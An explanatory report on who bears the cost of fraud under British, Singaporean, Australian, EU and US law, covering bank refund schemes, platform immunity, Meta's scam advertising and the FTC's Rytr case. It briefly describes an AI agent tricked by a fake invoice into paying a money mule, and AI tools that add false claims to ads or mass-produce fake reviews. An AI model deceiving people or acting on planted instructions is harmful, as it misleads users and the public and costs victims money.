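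Honest customers are most at risk of losing their accounts at the receiving bank, which, like a card issuer that earns a few cents on each payment, earns little from each customer compared with what it could owe for fraud. If the bank earns £100 a year from a current account and would owe £10,000 if a mule used it to take the retiree's £20,000, it can expect to save money by closing the account once the chance of that exceeds 1 in 100 a year. Some firms told Frontier Economics that they or their competitors might stop serving higher-risk groups.

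Small firms are less able to absorb mistakes. Annual refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5 percent of revenue at most firms in the sample, but at one firm they rose by 2.6 percent.

### Rules that reach phone companies and platforms

The gang has usually spent hours or weeks persuading the retiree by the time a bank sees her transfer. In the first half of 2026, 58 percent of British APP cases began on online platforms and 16 percent on phone networks, according to UK Finance figures reported by Business Quarter. Each accounted for a third of the losses. Platforms and phone companies do not contribute to refunds under the British scheme.

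UK Finance, which represents the firms that currently pay, wants phone companies and platforms to help pay for fraud prevention. The least-cost avoider argument partly supports this. A social network that removes one fake investment advertisement may protect hundreds of people, while a bank has to stop each of their payments separately. The Payment Systems Regulator has promised to publish data by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use. Singapore, Australia and the European Union have each gone further.

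**Singapore** lists each company's duties and makes the first one that failed pay. Its Shared Responsibility Framework took effect in December 2024 as guidelines from the financial regulator and the telecoms regulator. A bank must, among other things:

- impose a 12-hour wait on risky activities after someone sets up a new digital security token
- alert the customer immediately to outgoing payments and risky changes to her account
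- provide a way to report fraud and freeze the account at any hour
- watch for signs that someone is rapidly draining an account

Phone companies must block texts that use a registered sender name but come from an unauthorized source, and filter out texts that contain known phishing links.

After a scam, investigators look at the bank first. If it failed a duty that bears on the loss, it repays the customer in full, even if the phone company also failed one. If the bank met all its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company repays the customer. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. The listed duties make clear exactly what companies must do, but a bank gains nothing under the framework by taking other precautions.

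The framework covers only phishing, in which the victim enters her login details on a fake website and criminals then move the money. It doesn't cover people who send the money themselves. For those cases, Singapore relies partly on a 2025 law that lets the police order banks to restrict an apparent scam victim's account, initially for 30 days. This may protect a victim who refuses to believe she is being deceived, but it also takes away an adult's control of her own money.

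EU law already treats phishing victims more generously. In October 2026 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a Polish woman who had typed her bank login into a fake site and lost about €700. Her bank had refused a refund, calling her grossly negligent. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) explains that the bank had to refund her by the end of the next business day, but could try to recover the money from her later if it proved gross negligence. The bank can withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer herself of fraud and reports that to the authorities. Under Singapore's framework, she would have received nothing if the bank and phone company had done what the list requires.

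**Australia** relies on broader duties. Its parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. Companies it covers must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. They must also report scam intelligence, respond to victims' complaints and have internal policies for all of this. Penalties can exceed A$50 million. The duties bind an industry only after a minister designates it, and the government said it would begin with banks, phone companies and some digital platforms (social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging). Detailed codes for each industry were to follow.

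Australian scam victims have no automatic right to a refund. They have to show that a company breached its duties, through a complaint to the company, an outside dispute body or a court. Where several companies are at fault, they can share the loss in proportion to their responsibility. Unlike the British split, this puts the cost on whoever was careless. But victims have to prove what a company, such as a social network, should have noticed, using records that the company holds.

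The Australian law also protects companies that act on a reasonable suspicion. A platform that suspends an account while investigating a suspected scam isn't liable to the account's owner if it acts in good faith and proportionately. This protection encourages platforms to act quickly, and its 28-day maximum limits how long an honest user can be locked out on suspicion alone.

**The European Union** is about to extend refunds to some scam victims who made the payment themselves. Its Payment Services Regulation would require banks to refund customers tricked into paying by a fraudster posing as their bank, if they report the scam to the police and the bank. The refund would be due within 15 business days, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

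The bank could then seek compensation from an online platform. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* says a platform that was told about fraudulent content and failed to remove it will be liable to payment firms that have refunded the victims. The law firm Freshfields describes this as a right of recourse against hosting providers, companies that store material for their users. The bank would still have to show that the content led to the payment. The rule gives banks a new reason to search for fake pages and report them, because any report a platform ignores could later support a claim.

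As of early December 2026, the regulation is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on December 1, and the full parliament's final vote is due on December 14. Companies will then have a transition period before the rules apply.

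### One scam under four sets of rules

Suppose the retiree first met the gang through a social network advertisement for a free "account security check". She left her phone number, a man claiming to work for her bank called, and she transferred 20,000 in her local currency to a mule's account at another bank. Another user had reported the advertisement a week earlier, but the network left it up.

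| Where she lives | What she gets back | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| UK | At least £19,900, usually within days | Her bank and the mule's bank, half each |
| Singapore | Nothing under the framework, since she sent the money herself | The retiree |
| Australia, once all three industries have duties | Some or all of it, if she shows that a company breached a duty | The companies at fault; otherwise the retiree |
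| EU, once the new rules apply | The full amount, if she reports to the police and her bank | The social network, if her bank can prove its claim; otherwise her bank |

Small changes to the story would change who bears the loss. If the caller had posed as a tax official, the EU's new refund for bank impersonation wouldn't apply, while the British refund would stay the same. If nobody had reported the advertisement, the European bank would have no claim against the network, but an Australian victim could still argue that the network should have found it. If the retiree had sent the money to a crypto exchange, she would get nothing under the British scheme.

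Under the British and EU rules, the victim does not have to work out which company failed. She deals with her own bank, and the companies settle the rest among themselves. This is an advantage when a scam crosses several services, because the victim usually has the least evidence about what went wrong.

### Where AI agents fit

None of the four systems lists AI agent providers among its responsible companies. The systems differ in how easily a government could add them. In Australia, a minister could designate AI services as a regulated industry without a new act of parliament, after considering matters such as the level of scam activity and the likely effects of regulation. Singapore's regulators could revise their guidelines, although they would need authority over those companies. Britain would probably need new legislation, because the Payment Systems Regulator's powers cover payment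 systems and the firms that take part in them.

The EU rule depends on what a company does. A provider whose agent phones the retiree or writes the gang's messages isn't obviously storing content for a user, so it may not count as a hosting provider. If the same provider also lets users publish websites, and the gang publishes a fake bank page there, the case for liability is much stronger. A bank would then have a claim over the page, but perhaps none over the phone call, even though the call was the main thing that persuaded the retiree.

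In Britain, the two banks would repay the retiree and the agent provider would owe nothing, even if it had a transcript of the whole scam. The banks would have no special right to recover the money from the provider.

Inbound fraud raises a harder question about who the scammer deceived. The British scheme covers a consumer whom someone has manipulated, deceived or persuaded into authorizing a payment. Suppose a user lets her agent pay bills by bank transfer, and a fake invoice she never saw tricks it into sending £900 to a money mule. Her bank could say that the scheme doesn't apply because nobody deceived her, and that the transfer was authorized because she gave the agent permission to pay. She would reply that the money didn't go where she intended, which is also part of the scheme's definition. Australia's law covers both direct and indirect attempts to deceive a consumer, and the word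 "indirect" may help a user whose agent was deceived.

The route the money takes could also determine whether the British scheme covers the loss. If the user first moves £900 from her bank to her own account with an agent's wallet, the scheme normally doesn't cover that transfer because both accounts are hers. The onward payment to the mule might qualify if it travels over Faster Payments from a firm that the scheme covers, but it won't if the wallet pays in stablecoins.

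British regulators have begun to examine AI agents but have not settled these points. In January 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks' treatment of customers, opened a review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, including agents that act for consumers. The refund rules are based on the assumption that a person decides to pay.

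## Online platforms: immunity, and immunity with conditions

In most American courts, the social network that left up the retiree's scam advertisement would owe her nothing, even though another user had reported it. US law generally protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. American copyright law and the European Union's Digital Services Act also protect them, but only if they meet conditions such as acting on reports.

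### One fake advertisement under three laws

Suppose a scammer buys an advertisement in which a famous investor appears to recommend a private stock-tips group. The investor knows nothing about it. A viewer reports the advertisement to the platform showing it, but the platform ignores the report. A second viewer then joins the group and loses $10,000.

**Section 230** of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A claim therefore fails if it seeks to hold the service liable for publishing, or failing to remove, another person's content. A viewer defrauded by a scammer's post on a social network can sue the scammer, if she can find him, but can't sue the network for publishing the post.

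Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court held in 1995 that the online service Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because it removed some offensive posts and missed others. That ruling gave services a reason not to moderate at all. In 1997 a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* that the law protects a service even after someone tells it about a harmful post. American law therefore treats a platform more like a phone company than like a bookstore, which is liable for a book it knows to be defamatory. The main exceptions are for federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking.

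**Section 512** of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, makes immunity conditional. If the advertisement uses a copyrighted photograph of the investor, the photographer can send the network a notice, and the network must remove the picture promptly to keep its immunity. This means the photographer can get the advertisement taken down more easily than the woman who lost $10,000 to it. The advertiser can send a counter-notice, and the network then restores the picture 10 to 14 business days later unless the photographer sues. The network must also have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, but it doesn't have to search for infringement.

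The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, extends the notice principle to all illegal content. A host that knows about such content and doesn't act promptly loses its immunity. Under the new EU payment rules, it may also have to compensate a fraud victim's bank. Platforms must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organizations that national regulators have approved for their expertise. Marketplaces must collect a trader's contact details, identity document and payment account details before letting it sell. The act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post, though the largest platforms must assess and reduce risks across their services.

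| | Section 230 | Section 512 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Most content from other people | Copyright infringement | All illegal content |
| After a valid report | No duty to act | Remove it or lose immunity | Act on it or lose immunity |
| Repeat offenders | No duty to act | Cut them off in appropriate cases | Suspend them after a warning |
| Identity checks | None | None | Traders on marketplaces |
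| Remedy for mistaken removal | None | Counter-notice | Reasons, a complaint process and an outside dispute body |

The United States also has a narrow identity rule for marketplaces, the INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023. Marketplaces must collect and verify the bank details, tax number and contact information of sellers that make at least 200 sales of new goods and take at least $5,000 within a 12-month period, and suspend those that don't cooperate. Sellers that take $20,000 or more a year must also disclose their name and address to buyers. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the act. In the FTC's first case, the shopping platform Temu agreed in September 2025 to pay $2 million.

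These thresholds exempt people who sell a few things from home, but they can also exempt a fast fraud. A fake seller that takes orders for 150 cameras at $600 each collects $90,000 without reaching 200 sales. The act also doesn't cover advertising, so a scammer who buys an ad for his own website never has to pass the check.

### What Meta knew about scam advertising

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is the best-documented example of how a platform with broad immunity handles fraud. In November 2025 Reuters began publishing reports on internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces those reports. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a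 day, which earned it about $7 billion a year. The $7 billion is the better measure of fraud because the $16 billion includes revenue from advertisements for illegal gambling and banned medical products.

Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more for their advertisements. A high threshold protects honest businesses, because banning 1,000 advertisers that each had an 80 percent chance of being fraudulent would shut out about 200 honest ones. Meta could instead have held the advertisements of all 1,000 until the advertisers proved who they were. One vendor quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser for identity checks, or $20,000 for all 1,000.

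Meta was also more lenient with big customers, which the threshold doesn't explain. A small advertiser had to be caught promoting financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some large accounts could collect more than 500 strikes. Users' reports had little effect. In 2023 staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent. A hacker took over a Canadian air force recruiter's account to promote a crypto scam. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline. A former colleague who trusted her lost C$40,000.

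The documents also show how Meta weighed the cost of prevention. It expected fines of up to $1 billion but earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to reduce company revenue by more than 0.15 percent, or about $135 million over six months.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15 percent was a projection, not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58 percent in 18 months. The decline could reflect less fraud, or users could have stopped reporting scams to a company that rarely responded.

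### Verifying advertisers in Taiwan

Taiwan tried a stricter rule after an earlier law on financial advertising disappointed its regulators. They required large platforms to verify every advertiser and threatened to fine them $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. According to the documents reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes, Meta's staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

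Taiwan's digital ministry said that investment scam advertisements then fell by 96 percent. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by at most 29 percent. The lower figure better reflects the effect of identity checks alone, because Taiwan also scanned advertisements with its own AI system and opened a public reporting portal.

Some of the fraud moved to other countries, where Meta's system showed the blocked advertisements to more people. This recovered much of the revenue, and Meta's staff noted that the harm had moved too. A rule in one country can therefore protect its residents while doing much less to reduce fraud worldwide.

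Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 percent, or roughly $7.9 billion a year at 2024 levels. It also estimated that liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. Unlike the fines Meta expected, liability on that scale would make verification look much cheaper by comparison. Stone replied that verification is no "silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools. A consultant's report to Meta partly supports him, because it found that advertisers in China were already using AI to produce fake identity documents.

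### Lawsuits that try to get around Section 230

After the first Reuters report, two US senators asked federal regulators to investigate Meta, and the European Commission requested information about its handling of scam advertising, citing doubts about compliance. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta on December 23, 2025, according to NCLC's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a class action in Washington, D.C., in April, accusing Meta of misleading users about its role in fraud. California's Santa Clara County sued in May, seeking restitution and a court order against the practices, according to Reuters' *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (2026).

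On October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam advertising. The state accuses Meta of helping to design and target the advertisements while telling the public that it worked hard to stop them (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*).

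These suits target Meta's own statements and tools because Section 230 would probably bar a claim that Meta failed to remove someone else's advertisement. *People of the State of California v. Meta*, by BLB&G, a law firm for the plaintiffs, argues that Meta's AI tools materially contribute to the fraud. According to Winters, who writes for the Consumer Federation, Meta has nonetheless invoked Section 230 and its terms of service against the D.C. suit.

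Private plaintiffs have already tested several ways around the immunity, with mixed results.

Facebook users sued Meta after buying from fraudulent advertisers. One had ordered a car assembly kit. Facebook removed that advertiser after he complained, but the advertiser returned under another name, according to Goldman's *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the users' non-contract claims, but it sent the contract claims, which alleged that Meta had broken its promises, back to the trial judge to reconsider. The judge let them proceed, according to Atkins's *Meta Can't Ditch Revived Contract Fight Over Scam Ads* (2025).

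Meta has since argued on appeal that its terms do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)). Even if the users win, a company can avoid similar claims by promising less. Victims who never had an account also have no claim under contract law.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said they lost more than $300 million in a scheme that promised daily returns of 30 to 40 percent, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. They alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool wrote some of the false text and generated images for the scammers. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta if this was true, because Meta had created the wording, even though scammers had inspired it.

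On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which two financial advisers complained that scammers had used their likenesses and that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements. He called the targeting tools "content neutral on their own" (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*). The advisers then narrowed their case to impersonation in encrypted WhatsApp chats, which Meta says Section 230 covers completely (Stanciuc (2026), *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). At a hearing in August, the judge found Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

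Seeborg still dismissed the investors' case in *Bouck* in June. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, explains that a federal law on securities litigation bars state-law class claims based on false statements that led people to buy certain stocks. The investors escaped Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped write the false statements, but that argument brought their claims under the securities law. Another judge rejected two similar suits in July. Other courts can still follow the reasoning in the ruling on AI text, but it doesn't bind them.

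Courts have mostly continued to protect platforms sued only for hosting or targeting fraudulent content. A federal judge in Baltimore threw out a suit over fake real estate advertisements in June 2026 (MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026)). In September a California judge held that Section 230 barred claims over crypto-scam apps in Google's app store, though the plaintiffs may amend their complaint (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). The plaintiffs had argued that Google falsely advertised the store as safe, so claims based on a company's own statements don't always succeed.

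When a judge denies immunity, a platform may now have to defend the case for years before it can appeal. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) dismissed Meta's immediate appeals in cases about addictive design, holding that the court did not yet have jurisdiction. At the hearing, the judges had suggested that Section 230 protects companies from liability but not from being sued, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Signals It Will Likely Not Address Section 230 Questions* (2026). This gives companies more reason to settle, even when they might eventually win.

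### What conditions cost honest users

Conditional immunity encourages hosts to remove whatever someone complains about. A host that removes a lawful picture risks annoying a customer, but one that keeps an infringing picture can owe up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement.

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield measured the result in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They sampled from more than 108 million takedown requests, nearly all sent to Google's search engine by automated systems. In about 4 percent, the material plainly didn't match the copyrighted work. Another 28 percent, roughly, raised questions about their validity, for instance because the use might have been lawful. The 4 percent is the firmer estimate of mistakes and amounts to about 4.5 million requests across the full set. These figures count faulty requests, not wrongful removals, since Google refused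 some of the requests.

YouTube reported that its copyright matching system, which goes beyond what the law requires, made about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about 0.5 percent of them and won 60 percent of those disputes, or roughly 2.2 million. More claims may have been wrong, since many people may not have bothered to object or may have been afraid to. A counter-notice under Section 512 requires the user to give a name and address and accept the possibility of a lawsuit. A fraud rule with the same procedure would discourage honest people who value their privacy from objecting, while a scammer could open another account.

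Removing immunity altogether for one kind of harm can have larger side effects. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which created an exception to Section 230 for certain sex-trafficking claims and state prosecutions. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution. Within days of the vote, Craigslist closed its American personal ads section, though most of the people who used it were not trafficking anyone. Craigslist said it couldn't take the legal risk without jeopardizing its other services.

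Official evidence of FOSTA's benefits is limited. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new crime only once and that no victim had won damages under the law's civil provision. Prosecutors already had other charges that worked, such as money laundering. The office also found that the market had spread across more sites, some of them abroad, which made it harder for police to obtain evidence.

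*Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) surveyed 98 sex workers online, and about 72 percent said they had become less financially secure. The researchers recruited them through sex workers' networks, so they may not be typical. Federal agents also seized Backpage, the leading site for sex work advertisements, days before FOSTA became law, so neither study can fully separate the effects of the seizure from those of the law. The evidence on FOSTA's side effects is therefore only suggestive, but the evidence that it gave prosecutors or victims a useful new tool is even weaker.

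The case for a stricter rule is stronger for fraud than for copyright, because a fake bank page has no lawful version, while a copyright takedown often depends on the hard legal question of whether a use was fair. But many scams are less obvious than a fake bank page. When Singapore's police gave Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23 percent violated the letter of its policies. The rest included offers of 80 percent off designer clothes, which an honest shop might also make.

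### Could an agent provider claim immunity?

Section 230 protects a service from liability only for information that someone else provided. The statute defines an "information content provider" as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Courts have narrowed this definition by asking whether the company materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The court in *Bouck* applied this test, which Tushnet (2026) discusses in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*. A site that corrects the spelling in a defamatory post keeps its immunity because the correction didn't make the post defamatory.

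An agent does many things during a task, so its provider could be immune for some of them and not others. Under current law, the likely results are as follows.

| What the agent does | Who supplied the content | Provider's chance of immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards a message the user wrote | The user | Good |
| Corrects the grammar of the user's script | Almost entirely the user | Fairly good |
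| Writes a scam script from a short instruction | The user and the agent | Poor, if other courts follow *Bouck* |
| Repeats a fake shop's claims to its own user | The shop, unless the agent adds to them | Uncertain |
| Pays the fake shop | Nobody, since a payment is an act | Very poor |

The last row follows from the wording of Section 230. A lawsuit over a payment doesn't treat the provider as a publisher. In *Bolger v. Amazon*, the court held that Section 230 didn't bar a claim over a defective battery, because the claim rested on Amazon's part in the sale, not on the text of the listing. An agent that chooses a shop and pays it arguably plays a larger part in the purchase than a marketplace does.

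Providers have a reasonable argument for the third row. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter contend that a generative tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful, and that its output depends on the user's input. On this view the agent is a neutral tool, like the targeting system in *Suddeth*. A provider could add that without immunity it would have to refuse anything that looked like a scam, including requests from a novelist writing a con man's dialogue or a bank preparing a training exercise.

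The weakness in this argument is that a text generator, unlike a targeting system, can add false statements. When the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested Meta's tools, he wrote an advertisement asking whether people wanted to earn 10 percent a week. Meta's AI suggested new text promising a steady income from "our proven system", according to the reports reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes. Horwitz had no system, so the suggested text added a false claim and made the advertisement more deceptive. That makes it hard to say that the user alone supplied the fraud.

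Goldman notes that *Bouck* could mean Section 230 rarely applies to new AI text, as opposed to text a model copies from a user or a source. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it doesn't cover generative AI. Their view isn't binding, but it fits the phrase "in whole or in part" better than the neutral-tool argument does.

AI companies have been slow to test whether Section 230 protects them. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds, partly because the journalist who received the text didn't believe it. That month, a federal judge in Florida let most claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character.AI. Neither company relied on Section 230 in the arguments that led to those rulings. They may have doubted that it would work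 or wanted to avoid a precedent against them.

A provider without immunity isn't automatically liable, as the investors in *Bouck* found. A victim still has to show that the provider breached a duty and caused the loss. For fraud, that usually means proving negligence or knowing assistance.

Congress has considered settling the question. A 2023 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have removed Section 230 immunity from civil claims involving generative AI, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. Its wording was so broad that a platform might have lost immunity for a user's post because an AI tool had corrected the grammar. In December 2025 a group of senators proposed repealing Section 230 entirely after two years. These two bills would only remove a defense, but the AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a duty by treating AI systems as products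 and letting people sue over defective designs.

A legislature could instead offer agent providers conditional immunity, but it couldn't just copy the existing rules. Section 512's hosting provision and its European counterpart protect companies that store material for users, and EU law denies this protection to a service that plays an active role in the content. Removing content also works poorly against an agent's fraud. A fake advertisement stays online until someone takes it down, but a phone call is over by the time the victim reports it. Suspending the user's account before the agent calls the next person would be more useful, so the rule on repeat offenders is a better model than the rule on removing content.

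## Selling tools that others use for fraud

A supplier usually isn't responsible for a crime that a customer commits with its product. A print shop can sell 5,000 sheets of letterhead to a stranger without asking what he'll write on them, but it can't make the sale if he has told the owner he plans to pose as a bank. Where Section 230 doesn't protect an agent provider, its liability under American law will likewise depend mostly on what it knew. In 2024 the FTC tried to hold an AI company liable without proving that kind of knowledge, but reversed itself a year later.

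### Rytr's review writer

Rytr sold subscriptions to an AI writing service with 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts and story plots. From April 2021, one of them was writing testimonials and reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user picked a tone and entered a few keywords, and the service wrote up to three reviews to copy and post elsewhere. One user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and Rytr produced a review in which a thrilled dog owner said their pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat.

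A subscriber could generate unlimited text for $29 a month. The FTC found 114 subscribers who had each generated more than 1,000 reviews, and 24 who had generated more than 10,000. One produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or about 1,260 a day. Another produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of violating Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. It argued that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a doctrine that makes a company liable for giving others the tools to deceive. It also called the service unfair, arguing that fake reviews were likely to mislead shoppers and that the feature had "no or de minimis" legitimate use.

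Rytr settled, and the commissioners approved the final order by three votes to two on December 16, 2024. It barred Rytr from offering any service dedicated to writing reviews or marketed for that purpose. Consumer groups wanted the order to also make Rytr restrict its output when a prompt was clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk. The FTC (2024) declined, replying that the ban was already broad enough. The order therefore removed the review-writing option from Rytr's service but didn't require the company to stop subscribers from requesting reviews through its blog-writing tool.

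The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, and Rytr agreed to the change. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gives legal reasons. The complaint hadn't alleged that anyone posted a review written by Rytr, or that Rytr knew customers were using its reviews to deceive people.

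By then, the agency had only two commissioners, Mark Meador and Andrew Ferguson. Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024, was now the chair. No court ever ruled on the theory, so a later commission could try it again.

### Is a risky feature enough?

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) traces the doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that falsely labeled its clothing as wool. The retailers who bought it knew the truth, but their customers didn't, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible. The order that set aside the Rytr settlement recognizes three grounds for liability in later cases: the company gives sellers deceptive marketing material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law.

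Ferguson thought Rytr's conduct met none of these tests. Someone could write a false review with the tool, but they could also do so with a pencil or a word processor, and an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft and correct the mistakes. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) adds that an invented detail might help such a customer. Someone reviewing dog shampoo might read the generated line about shedding and remember that her own dog had started to shed more. Holyoak also objects to using settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject, since other companies change their behavior in response.

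Consumer Reports (2024), the product-testing organization, defended the case by pointing out that since 2005 the FTC had brought nearly a hundred cases against companies whose weak security let attackers reach consumers' data, even though the companies never wanted the attacks. It also cited the FTC's successful case against Qchex, a website that let customers create checks on any bank account number without proving that they controlled the account.

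Consumer Reports denied that this approach amounts to strict liability. A practice is unfair under the FTC Act only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm, consumers can't reasonably avoid that harm, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A company therefore only has to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, though it should do more if its product's design makes misuse likely. This standard is close to negligence and doesn't depend on what the company knew about any particular customer.

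Qchex is a weaker precedent for the Rytr case than it first appears, because there the FTC had a long record of actual fraud, for which Qchex had frozen more than 13,000 accounts. In Rytr's case the FTC didn't identify any posted reviews, although the heaviest users had generated hundreds of thousands of reviews. The complaint also doesn't give the number of people who used the review tool, so nobody could calculate how many used it honestly. Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the case if the tool had no legitimate use, so he and the majority disagreed partly about whether it had one, which neither side had measured.

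The dissents describe an honest reviewer using the feature, but that example doesn't explain the subscriber who generated 1,260 handbag and watch reviews a day. A limit of 50 reviews a month would have stopped the heaviest users and inconvenienced very few honest ones. The FTC instead banned the feature for everyone, then lifted the ban without asking for a limit.

The argument about lawful use will rarely help a regulator against a general-purpose agent, which has many lawful uses. It might apply to a narrow feature, such as a ready-made voice that introduces itself as a named bank's fraud department. For most agents, a regulator using this doctrine would have to prove what the provider knew or had reason to know.

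### Assisting and facilitating

The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule prohibits giving a seller or telemarketer "substantial assistance or support" while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that they are violating the rule's main prohibitions, which include lying to customers. Lawyers call this violation assisting and facilitating, and a supplier can commit it without speaking to a victim.

Conscious avoidance is meant to catch a company that suspects the truth and makes sure not to confirm it. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court defined the similar idea of willful blindness as believing that wrongdoing is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning of it (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). A company that should have noticed a fraud but didn't is only negligent. Courts don't have to follow the patent definition exactly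 in telemarketing cases, but a provider's lawyers would certainly argue for it.

In practice, the FTC relies on evidence that someone warned the company. In 2020 the payment processor First Data agreed to pay $40 million to settle charges that it had assisted several scams. One of its sales agents had opened accounts that let the scams take card payments through shell companies. The FTC alleged that banks, First Data employees and others had repeatedly warned the company about the agent, but it kept processing the payments. The settlement also required First Data to screen high-risk merchants more closely.

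The FTC's case against XCast Labs, an internet phone company, relied on similar warnings. The agency had warned XCast in writing in 2020, and industry investigators had repeatedly traced illegal robocalls to its customers. The government sued in 2023, alleging that XCast had kept carrying the calls. In January 2024 XCast agreed to screen its customers and accepted a $10 million penalty, which it didn't have to pay because it couldn't afford to. Even with clear evidence that a supplier knew about illegal use, the government may collect nothing if the supplier is small.

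The rule covers only telephone campaigns that sell something or ask for donations, so it doesn't cover fraud carried out entirely by email. It also may not apply to a gang that phones retirees and tells them to move their savings to a "safe" account, because the gang isn't obviously selling anything.

### The proposal to cover suppliers of impersonation tools

A separate FTC rule from 2024 fills part of this gap by banning people from posing as a business or government agency, whether or not they use a phone. The FTC twice considered extending the rule to suppliers. Its first draft covered anyone who provided the means for impersonation, regardless of what they knew. Commenters objected that this would make suppliers strictly liable even if they had no idea what their customers were doing, and the FTC dropped the provision, as Ferguson recounts.

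In March 2024 the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* proposed a narrower version, which would have covered companies that provided goods or services they knew, or had reason to know, customers would use for impersonation. This would have worked well for AI agents, because the rule bans impersonating a bank whether the agent does it by phone, text or email.

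That December the FTC announced it would not proceed with the provision "at this time". The impersonation rule itself remains in force, and the FTC (2026) still listed it in its August regulatory agenda, so the agency could return to the idea. Even the current chairman, Ferguson, might not object to the wording, because in his Rytr dissent he cited the March proposal as an example of the FTC accepting that it must prove knowledge.

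### Twitter v. Taamneh

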